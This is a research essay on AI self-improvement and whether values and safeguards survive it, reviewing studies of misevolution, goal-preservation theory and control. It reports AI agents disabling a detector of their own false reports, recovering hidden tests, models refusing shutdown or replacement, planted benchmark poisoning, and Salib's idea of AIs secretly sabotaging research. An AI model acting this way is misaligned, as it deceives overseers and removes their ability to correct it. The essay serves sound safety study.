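1. Capability depends on algorithms and on training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve about three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
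2. Algorithmic research depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If they matter equally, tripling the output with the same compute takes nine times the labour, because the effect of labour goes with its square root. Her range is four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report that their internal models speed them up about twelve times, which fits Cotra's result surprisingly well. But each step of her calculation rests on a simple assumption, and she calls the result very uncertain. If thinking can substitute for experiments more easily than she assumes, a much smaller speedup of researchers would produce the same doubling.

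A twelvefold gain would meet the 15% threshold only if those internal models scored no more than about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 had already reached that score, and the internal models are presumably ahead of it. A twelvefold gain for the staff is also a smaller gain in total research effort, which includes compute. So even taken at face value, this figure puts the average below the threshold, though the last few points may have been above it.

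### Agents without the researchers

AI systems get mixed results when they have to do research by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the tests that companies publish alongside new models. The models generally beat people who have had between 8 and 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they usually fail at complex debugging problems.

Evidence on larger pieces of research is just as uneven. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones, though a high rating doesn't show that an idea will work when tried. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

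Benchmark questions also differ from the problems in training a real language model, and newer models may already do better. These weaknesses don't contradict METR's estimate. A company can progress twice as fast with agents that never produce an important idea, provided that its researchers have enough ideas and used to spend most of their time on code. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they had seen "signs of life", or hints that this could change soon.

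Somebody also has to judge whether the next version is better, because a loop that accepts bad changes can make the system worse. The experiments where agents rewrote their own scaffolds used a fixed benchmark for this, but for a new training method, somebody has to decide which benchmark matters.

### One speedup and the next

Even if AI alone doubles the pace of progress, the speedup can fade. Suppose that coding agents suddenly double the amount of research a company gets done, and that the total elasticity is 0.8. Growth in algorithmic efficiency doubles too, but researchers then reach the harder problems sooner, and the growth rate declines as efficiency rises. Once efficiency has improved 32-fold, the growth rate is back to what it was before the agents arrived, because $32^{-0.2} = 0.5$, though the company is much further ahead than it would have been without them.

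Keeping the higher pace requires repeated boosts. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the loop produces those boosts without outside help. At Anthropic, the outside inputs have also grown. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute growing at its usual rate still contributes to progress. The 1.9 therefore reflects both the loop and its growing inputs, and a company with a total elasticity below 1 could produce the same number.

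Cotra would reply that the loop has only just started. If a more capable model speeds up the development of its successor by more than the last one did, a doubling this year could lead to a larger increase next year, and a simple extrapolation of that pattern reaches superintelligence within a year. Nobody has established that the pattern holds. One year of faster growth is consistent with both an accelerating process and a one-time gain from automating the coding. Several more generations of models would distinguish the two by showing whether the gain per index point keeps rising or starts to fall.

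A cleaner test would hold staff and compute fixed and see whether progress still speeds up. Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, so Cunningham and colleagues instead ask for data on how much companies spend on researchers, experiments and running AI, and on how much each new model adds to research. OpenAI has published one such figure, reporting that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. The increase reflects how much the company values the help, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research goes.

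### People in the loop

In today's improvement loop, AI systems help build their successors, and people run the process. People choose the projects, decide which results to believe and pay for the chips, so their speed limits how fast the loop can go. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. A company can therefore automate most of its research and see only a moderate acceleration, then get a much larger one from automating a little more.

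AI research can be dangerous even before it is fully automated. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking substantial acceleration before that point. If a laboratory worked ten times as fast, people would still be in charge, but they would have a tenth of the time to examine each model before its successor arrived.

To improve itself without people, a system would have to find ideas after the easy ones were gone, judge its own results honestly and obtain compute that somebody else controls. The NanoGPT experiment suggests that current agents are bad at finding such ideas, and models are also unreliable judges of their own work. A laboratory's staff can do all three, so the laboratory's improvement loop can become much faster while the system inside it remains unable to improve on its own. The staff can also stop the loop by no longer doing their part, but they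 gradually lose this option as they hand over more of the work.

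## Whether a system would want to modify itself

The fourth premise of the argument for danger is that something keeps the improvement process going. At an AI company, the staff's desire for better models is enough to do this. The premise also covers a system that keeps improving itself when nobody has asked it to. Here, a system "wants" something if it regularly chooses actions that bring it about, whether or not it feels anything.

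### Omohundro's drives

The usual case for expecting AI systems to want self-improvement comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He calls this desire a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, is a chess-playing robot. A single improvement to the efficiency of its algorithms makes it play better in every later game. The argument extends beyond chess because almost any goal is easier for a more capable system to reach.

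A change to the robot's goal would last just as long, and would be disastrous by the robot's present standards. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of someone trying to make the robot play checkers as well. The robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro's agents therefore have reason to improve their abilities while protecting their goals. They also have reason to study themselves closely before editing anything, since a careless edit might ruin their goals even if it improved their abilities.

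Omohundro doubts that developers could suppress a system's drive to improve itself, because a capable system would treat a locked file as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to editing its own code, it might build another system to do the improved computation, or add a new layer of software on top and edit that.

Omohundro allows exceptions to the drive to keep one's goals. A system short of storage might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. A system in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its opponent, because its threats are more credible if it really would retaliate at its own expense. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

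The argument assumes an agent that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal and can predict what those actions will do, including to itself. Omohundro also expects such systems to become more consistent over time, because inconsistency wastes resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for trips and never be satisfied. Economists have proved that an agent nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, which scores how good each outcome is.

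But the theorem doesn't determine what the utility function is about. An agent could be perfectly consistent and care only about finishing today's job. Suppose that rewriting its own tools takes an hour and then cuts the time for all later work by 10%. The rewrite saves time overall only if the agent has more than ten hours of work ahead of it. An agent fixing three failing tests has little reason to do it, while one with years to pursue an open-ended goal has a strong reason. Omohundro's drives are therefore much more plausible for long-running agents than for a chatbot that answers one question, and developers are building more long-running agents.

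### The chess player that changes its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument about keeping one's goals into mathematical form and looks for cases where it fails. In one example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. The agent would then be fully satisfied whatever happened on the board.

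Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let $u_t$ be the agent's present utility function and $u_{t+1}$ the one it will have after acting. Its policy $\pi$ is its present way of choosing actions, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will have afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic:

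$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

$Q$ is the value of an action and $V$ is the value of everything that follows it. The hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever goal it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present goal, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now. The realistic agent also uses its present goal, and takes into account that it will act differently if it is changed.

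For example, suppose that the agent wins 60% of its games but would win only 5% if it stopped caring which moves it made. Suppose also that $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that all the games after the change together count ten times as much as the first of them.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
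| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score in every future game, so it accepts the change. Afterwards it has no reason to play well, but it may have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case it cares only about its own survival and is hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switches it off.

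The realistic agent refuses because it predicts that its future self would lose nearly every game, and it still judges those games by whether it wins. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every policy it later adopts will perform just as well by the original standard. It can still change itself, for example by switching to a faster program that plays equally good moves.

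The ignorant agent has no motive either to type the command or to avoid typing it. It might damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. This is probably the most relevant case for current coding agents. An agent that edits its settings to get past an error, without predicting how the change will affect its behavior, can become less safe even if it has no drive to modify itself.

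A realistic agent is the least likely to corrupt its own goal, but it is also the hardest to correct. If its designers made a mistake in the original goal and try to fix it, the agent will resist, because the correction makes the future worse as judged by its present goal. Even an agent meant to learn better values over time would have reason to modify itself so that it stops learning.

The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of cheating, either. A realistic chess player won't alter its goal, but it might alter the program that reports who won. Everitt and colleagues leave this to earlier work by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, who give their agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. An agent that seeks reward will use the box to feed itself the maximum reward once it is confident enough that the box exists. If $\bar{r}$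 is the average reward it expects otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1, it needs a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. Of the four kinds of agent Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box, because it learns nothing from made-up inputs. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal as what should happen in the world rather than as a number in a register. That is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the system learns about the world only through its inputs.

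Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, where the only alternative to the agent's program is one that always gets zero reward, a reward-seeking agent's best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. Seeking reward could therefore make a system very reluctant to be modified.

All these results concern ideal agents with a known utility function, and Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. Language models have no such function written in their weights. The results show that one agent may want to modify itself while another that started with the same goal avoids doing so, but they can't show which kind of agent ordinary training produces.

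### Trusting a successor

Even a realistic agent has to predict what its changed self will do, and it can't fully predict this if the changed self is better at the task. If a chess program could predict every move of a stronger program, it would already play as well as the stronger one. The agent therefore has to rely on its changed self's reasoning in general, without checking each conclusion.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a self-modification only if they find a suitable proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. If such an agent has too much power to reason about itself, its logic becomes inconsistent and it may approve obviously bad changes, but with too little it can't approve even obviously good ones.

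The best-known form of this difficulty is the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and it wants to build a faster successor with the same rule and axioms. The agent can't check in advance every proof the successor will find, so it looks for a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Because the two share their axioms, proving this amounts to the agent proving that its own proofs are reliable.

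A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. Let $T$ be the agent's system of axioms and let $\Box P$ mean that $T$ can prove $P$. If $T$ is strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, then

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

The agent can prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe. It therefore has to check every action itself, which is the work that building a successor was supposed to avoid. It could instead give the successor a weaker set of axioms, which it can prove sound using its own stronger ones. But the successor would have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, and after enough generations the axioms would be too weak to be useful.

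Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for agents that require proof before accepting a new version of themselves. The scaffold-rewriting systems built since 2024 all rely on tests instead, and the theorem doesn't rule out accepting a new version because it scored well. An agent that relies on tests can keep improving itself, but a test can miss a change of goal that shows up only in situations the test doesn't include, so the agent risks creating a version that works against it.

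### Salib's objection

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks that this risk would put most AI systems off. His argument turns the standard case for fearing AI against the idea of self-improvement:

1. A highly capable AI threatens people because any level of capability can go with any goal, because most goals give a system reason to seize resources and avoid shutdown, and because giving it the right goal is hard.
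2. All of this is just as true when the maker is itself an AI, so an improved AI threatens the original.
3. An AI able to improve itself would understand the threat.
4. It would not yet know how to make the improved version share its goals.
5. It would therefore refrain, and several such AIs could cooperate to stop one another from going ahead.

Salib defends the second step by arguing that an AI may not have learned to value what its training rewarded. This is his reply to the objection that an AI, unlike a person, could simply reuse the formula that its developers wrote to reward it in training. Suppose that training rewarded an AI for making paperclips, and that the AI made them by bending wire and came to value bending wire for its own sake. An improved version trained on the same formula might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. It would make more paperclips,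 but the original would consider the casting a waste of metal.

AI systems have learned goals that differ from the ones they were rewarded for. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, in settings that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the extra keys were worthless. It had apparently learned to value keys. To pass on a goal like that deliberately, a system would have to find it among billions of weights, which is a problem human researchers haven't solved either.

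This argument applies whether the AI builds a separate successor or retrains itself, because in both cases it has to judge beforehand whether the later version will serve its present goal. Salib is in effect describing a realistic agent that is unsure what the modification will do.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising the risk, improving themselves, and aligning the improved version with their own goals. Most people can grasp the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment, so Salib expects the abilities to appear in that order. If alignment came before self-improvement, a system could improve itself without risking its goals. But Salib argues that alignment would then have to be easier than anyone thinks, which would be good news because people would probably solve it too.

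That last inference is weak, because a system only has to align its successor with its own goal, which may be much simpler than human values. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible could find it fairly easy to check whether its successor wants the same thing. One that cares about human welfare in all its complexity would have to be more careful. If so, the fear of self-improvement would mostly restrain systems that care about human welfare, which people have least reason to worry about.

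Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time around human-level ability, at least if AI systems get to decide. Progress has instead sped up, but people have been making the decisions, so he could reply that the prediction is still untested.

### Replies

Some improvements carry little risk of changing a system's goals. Salib concedes this for faster hardware, but he suspects that thinking much faster might itself change what a system pursues. He also expects that a system would need to do something conspicuous to get faster hardware, such as build a chip factory, though it could rent more servers instead. In the scaffold experiments, one of the changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine gave the agent an editor that shows selected lines of a file, and it is hard to see how that would change what the agent values. Salib warns that a copy of an AI may become its competitor if each cares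 only about what it achieves itself, but an AI could run copies on short tasks and delete them afterwards.

This reply is incomplete, because a system needs new weights to exceed the limits of its present model, and Salib's worry is most serious for changes to weights. A cautious system might therefore improve its scaffold freely but leave its weights alone. Scaffold improvements would still be enough for the modest version of the argument for danger if the system was already close to escaping its operators' control.

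A system may also misjudge the risk. A program can improve itself by trial and error, generating variations, testing them and keeping the best, without representing its own goals. Salib argues that anything clever enough to improve itself must understand that an improved agent could have different goals, but he deliberately leaves such programs out because he is answering the classic picture of AI as a rational agent pursuing a goal. This simplifies his argument but excludes much of the self-modification that researchers have observed. In the weight-editing experiments by Fan and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model tested its changes badly and submitted an edit that reduced its own accuracy to zero. A system that misses damage like that can hardly be relied on to notice a subtle shift in its goals, and such shifts do occur in agents that modify themselves.

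Even a system that correctly judged the risk of modifying itself might take it. If the developer is going to replace it next month anyway, leaving itself unchanged won't preserve it or its goals, but a risky improvement might at least give those goals a chance.

People can also order the self-improvement loop to run regardless of what the system prefers. Salib accepts that developers could push AI past human level with or without its cooperation. When a company tells an agent to help train the next model, the agent's reluctance matters only if the agent acts on it. An open refusal would slow the company down until it found a model that would comply.

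Salib suggests that AI systems might also stop human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing useless results. He presents this as a way AI might save people from building superintelligence. But developers whose systems secretly sabotage their work have already lost much of their control over them, even if no system ever improves itself.

His objection still shows that a system with a goal doesn't necessarily want to improve itself, and that a careful agent could have strong reasons to wait. This is a reason to think a system is less likely to start an intelligence explosion on its own initiative, but it doesn't refute the fourth premise while companies supply the motive for self-improvement.

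### Stated preferences of current models

Salib's argument assumes that an AI regards its improved version as something other than itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how much a model's answers depend on what it considers itself to be. They fine-tuned five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma-4-31B, on 1,200 short dialogues about identity. Different versions of each model learned that they are their weights, the running process, the whole model family, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, but contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

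Hao and Ho then described proposals to end one of these things and asked the model to approve or decline. Each proposal specified that the work would get done equally well either way. Averaging the results for the five models gives these rates of refusal:

| What the proposal would replace or end | Original models | Models trained to identify with it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 53% | 71% |
| The running process | 29% | 62% |
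| The model family | 39% | 82% |
| The goal | 69% | 69% |
| The preferences | 97% | 91% |

Training clearly made models more protective of their weights, process or family. Hao and Ho also report gains of 8 points for goals and 24 for preferences, but those figures are close to the differences between each version and the other trained versions, and there was no gain over the original models.

Before any training on identity, the original models usually declined to have their goals or preferences replaced, as Omohundro would predict. But the proposals offered no benefit, and a sensible technician would also turn down a pointless change to a working system. Three of the five averages for the original models are also shaky, because gpt-oss gave a usable answer in only 9 of 64 attempts on replacing its weights, 9 on its goal and 12 on its preferences.

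The models considered a proposal to run a complete copy of themselves somewhere that didn't need one. The original models approved 15% of the time on average, while versions trained to identify with something that can exist in several places at once, such as weights or a goal, approved 42% to 53% of the time. The change varied widely between models. Approval fell from 69% to between 3% and 12% in Gemma, but rose from almost nothing to between 12% and 97% in the other four. The trained versions also became more willing to copy an unrelated system, so part of the effect was a general tolerance for copying. Approving somebody else's proposal is very different from making a copy unprompted, which other researchers have tested separately.

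What a model identified with also affected whether it would accept being replaced. Versions that could count a copy as themselves approved their own shutdown 74% to 95% of the time if an identical system took over the work, compared with 47% for the original models. If the replacement was unrelated, they approved 13% to 52% of the time, compared with 58% for the original models. So a model that identifies with its goal may not treat a successor that shares the goal as a threat, which would make Salib's reason for a system to hold back much weaker.

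In another scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and chose how to configure it. The original models made the successor follow the operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time, and about as often trained the successor to see itself as their continuation. The scenario left this choice to the model, so Hao and Ho overstate the result when they describe it as going against the operator's instruction. More worryingly, these three versions made the successor obey the old model ahead of the operator in 8% to 17% of their answers, which the original models never did.

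Every result comes from a choice between listed options in a single exchange. No model had tools or access to its own weights, so none could act on its answer, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the preferences carry over into behaviour. They trained each version only once, so the size of the effects could be partly due to chance. Every proposal to change or copy a model held its performance constant, so the answers are evidence about whether models protect what they are, but not about whether they would change themselves to become more capable.

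## What self-modification does to values and safeguards

The fifth premise of the argument for danger is that a system's aims and safeguards don't reliably survive the changes it makes to itself. This matters even if the system's capabilities never increase rapidly.

An agent that modifies itself can become unsafe in several ways. It may drift, for example by becoming slightly more willing to write malware each time it trains on mathematics, without anyone intending this or any single step looking alarming. It may game the measure it is optimising, raising its score without improving what the score is meant to track. An outsider may corrupt it by planting something that the agent then builds into itself. Or it may deliberately change its own goal. Most of the theory concerns deliberate goal changes, while most of the evidence concerns the other three.

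### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". They took agents that other researchers had designed to get better at ordinary work and tested how safely the agents behaved after improving. Each agent improved through changes to one of four things: the model's weights, its memory, its tools, or its workflow (the order in which the scaffold calls the model and combines its answers).

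| Route | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests, in one 7-billion-parameter model | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Unsafe choices in invented cases, average across models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools | Unsafe results when reusing home-made tools, average across models | No comparison | 65.5% | Not tried |
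| Tools | Refusals of downloaded code with hidden malware, best model | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The model in the first row was trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and earns a reward when a program confirms the answer. Every model trained on data it generated gave fewer safe answers afterwards, even when the data contained nothing harmful. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training, but did neither afterwards. This looks like the forgetting that SEAL's updates caused, except that the model forgot when to refuse rather than what a passage said.

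*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a bigger loss in models that initially refused nearly everything they should. Across three model families and two methods of self-training, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 training steps, with most of the loss in the first 200. The paper warns that longer training would probably make the loss worse. That may be true, but the paper also says the rates had levelled off by the end.

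In the memory experiment, the weights never changed. A coding agent did three rounds of work on 50 SWE-bench problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, and with those notes in its prompt, it refused only about half of them. Many of the other answers were useless as malware, but the share of requests that succeeded still rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and think for itself restored some of the lost safety.

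An agent can also learn from its memory to game its ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had received. None of the seven models they tested chose an unsafe action without the record, but with it they usually repeated whatever had earned good ratings. In one medical case, where the user had been shot, the model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

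The researchers wrote these records by hand so that high ratings would not match good service, so the 71.8% doesn't indicate how often an agent would collect such memories by itself. They also ran a simulation in which a customer-service agent gathered its own memories over 100 rounds. It behaved steadily through round 50, and a test at that point would have found nothing wrong. Some time after that, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned that refunds bring good ratings.

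In the tool route test, agents got two similar jobs in a row. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and the agent could save the tool it wrote. The second might involve an archive built to overwrite system files. Depending on the model, 56% to 76% of the second jobs went wrong.

Agents were even worse at spotting malicious code in projects from the internet. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the 371 poisoned samples. It refused 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess the project's safety first, so it could recognise most of the malware but usually didn't check for it without being told to.

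The workflow result has a simple explanation that involves no change in the model at all. A search program spent 20 rounds improving a coding workflow that began as a single call to the model. The best version made three separate attempts at each task and then used a further step to settle on an answer, which tended to favour the most detailed one. Suppose that each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, as before, and that the last step never chose a refusal if it had an alternative. The workflow would then refuse only when all three attempts did. If the attempts were independent, that would happen with probability

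$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8% of the time, which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so this is only a rough check. But the change itself is a very ordinary one. The Darwin Gödel Machine made it too, when it started trying each task several times and having a model pick the best result.

### How much of this comes from self-modification?

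*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues never established that self-evolution, rather than chance or some other factor, caused the failures. Chance can't explain a fall in the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% on 160 requests, but other factors might. The agent's notes made its prompt longer and filled it with coding advice, while the comparison prompt had no notes. A human-written coding guide of the same length might have weakened the refusals just as much. The result would then be less about self-modification and more about long prompts, though an agent that writes such notes every day would still have the problem.

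The objection is stronger for tools that the agents wrote and saved themselves. Nobody compared these agents with ones that wrote a new tool for each job, and those might have done equally badly. Nearly half of the failures came from using a sound tool without a check that the situation required, and saving the tool had little to do with that.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner design. Its agents save procedures from past work as reusable skills. Each episode alternates malicious tasks with related harmless ones. The researchers then clear the session, keep only the saved skills, and give the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe procedures, and 15 repeated the harm in the new session without being asked to. Self-modification carried the harm forward here, but a malicious user had introduced it, so this is closer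 to corruption than to drift.

### Gaming the checks

The Darwin Gödel Machine showed no harmful or malicious behaviour in its main runs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* also describes a safety experiment. Coding agents sometimes report using a tool, for instance to run a set of tests, when they never did. The researchers asked the system to evolve agents that didn't do this, and scored each version with a program that looked for certain markers in the agent's logs. One version got a high score by removing the markers, against instructions, so the program couldn't detect the false reports it was still making. The researchers call this "objective hacking".

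The system could do this without intending to deceive its makers. It produced variants and kept the ones that scored well, and a variant could score well by disabling the detector. This was possible because the agent could edit code that the measurement depended on, whereas an ordinary model can exploit a badly written test but usually can't switch it off.

Moving the test out of the agent's reach is harder than it sounds. Roesner and Kohno ran the Hyperagents system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model sometimes recovered the hidden tests and the reference solution from the project's version history, where the setup had accidentally left them. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak. The weaker models in the original experiments may never have used it, so their scores are not necessarily inflated. But self-improving agents are meant to become more capable, and a setup that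 may have been adequate for the weaker models failed with a more capable one.

### A poisoned benchmark

In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way to corrupt a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The corrupted compiler would insert a backdoor into other programs and corrupt any new version of itself that it compiled, even from clean source code. Roesner and Kohno tested whether something similar could happen to agents that rewrite themselves.

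The researchers imagined an attacker who can't tamper with the agent or its model and only supplies the benchmark that the agent uses to test itself. To pass the poisoned benchmark, the agent had to write code that skipped a standard check on secure internet connections. Skipping this check lets an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. After the agent had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave it ten ordinary tasks, three times each, that gave it no reason to skip the check. They then let the contaminated agents continue improving on other benchmarks to see whether the fault would go away.

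| Agent and model | Insecure solutions after poisoning | After more rounds on a clean benchmark | After a general security benchmark | After a benchmark aimed at this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine with altered prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

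Agents that had used only the clean benchmark wrote secure code every time, so the poison caused the fault. The fault persisted because, on an ordinary task, a program that skips the check still fetches the page and scores just as well, so the agent has no reason to remove the bad instruction. Only a benchmark designed by someone who already knew about the fault had much effect, and the agent deleted the instruction altogether only in Hyperagents.

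These results are easy to overstate because the attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine worked only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker couldn't do. The original prompt favors general improvements over fixes that suit a single task, which seems to have protected the system by accident. Even with the altered prompt, one model built an insecure tool but never used it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the secure option as the default.

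The researchers first tried five kinds of vulnerability, but only one worked well. They later got partial success with two more. Their attempts to plant a backdoor mostly failed. Every task in their benchmark pushed towards the same fault, and they leave open whether a few bad tasks hidden among hundreds of good ones would have any effect. The study shows that this kind of corruption can happen and can last, but not how often it would.

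The reviewers inside the Self-Improving Coding Agent performed badly. The system uses three copies of a model, each prompted differently, to review every change. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed the insecure instruction as a way to pass the benchmark. In the Claude run, the agent called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a correction, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was security. It approved the change in the first round, on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and objected in the next.

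In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider lasting corruption the main security difference between ordinary and self-modifying agents. Restarting an ordinary agent removes a malicious instruction, but an agent that has copied the instruction into its memory or tools will still have it after a restart. All 40 attacks they tried on Hermes, an open-source self-evolving framework, left a lasting change.

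### Agents that choose their own values

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing a deliberate change of goal. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov assigned no goal in some runs, asked the model to make itself happier in others, and asked it to make itself better in the rest. Each model did three runs of each kind, for 54 in total.

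No model wrote down a harmful value. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the runs without an assigned goal for words related to domination, deception and power-seeking, and found none. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model. Both Claude models always decided to stop, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o almost never did. Stroganov let one of its runs continue for 101 versions, and the basic vocabulary of values stayed the same throughout.

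This is mildly reassuring, because a strong hidden tendency to become something sinister might show up when models freely choose their own instructions. But a system prompt is a poor guide to what a model will do, and some of the evidence for that comes from the study itself. Stroganov regenerated answers under earlier and later versions of the prompts and had the same model compare them blind. In 20 comparisons from GPT-4o's improvement runs, it never reliably picked either answer. If replacing so much of the text changed the answers so little, the values in that text can't reveal much about behaviour.

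Behaviour can also change while stated values stay the same. The coding agent that lost nearly half of its refusals had been collecting advice on fixing software, where readers wouldn't expect to find a statement of values. A model with a harmful goal would have good reason to leave it out of its prompt if it understood that people would read the prompt. Words missing from a prompt are no better as evidence. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point. One of those runs, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.", which doesn't show that the model had stopped being helpful.

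The experiment also had no outside score to maximise, so it is a fair test of what models choose when left alone. But in the other studies, agents became less safe mostly while they were trying to get better at something.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values taken from a theory in psychology, such as one favouring bold changes and another favouring caution. On a programming-contest problem, they compared agents whose statements stayed fixed with agents that could edit them over 15 rounds. When the agents could edit their values, the gap between the best and worst average scores shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The bold agents scored lower than with fixed values, and the cautious ones scored higher.

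The gap narrowed only in scores on a single task. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the values became more alike, and a preference for bold coding is very different from a preference for human welfare. The agents showed no sign of pushing their initial values to an extreme, but they seem to have partly lost the values their designers chose. The value statements grew to several times their original length and filled up with advice about the task. This is somewhat discouraging for anyone who hopes an agent will preserve its initial values.

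### Keeping safeguards through many rounds

The safety rules in Liang and colleagues' experiment persisted because the surrounding program restored them before every session, so the agents couldn't change them. Zhang and colleagues suggest similarly giving the Darwin Gödel Machine an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Letting an agent rewrite every part of itself, including its own checks, is risky because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a safeguard then becomes another component to optimise.

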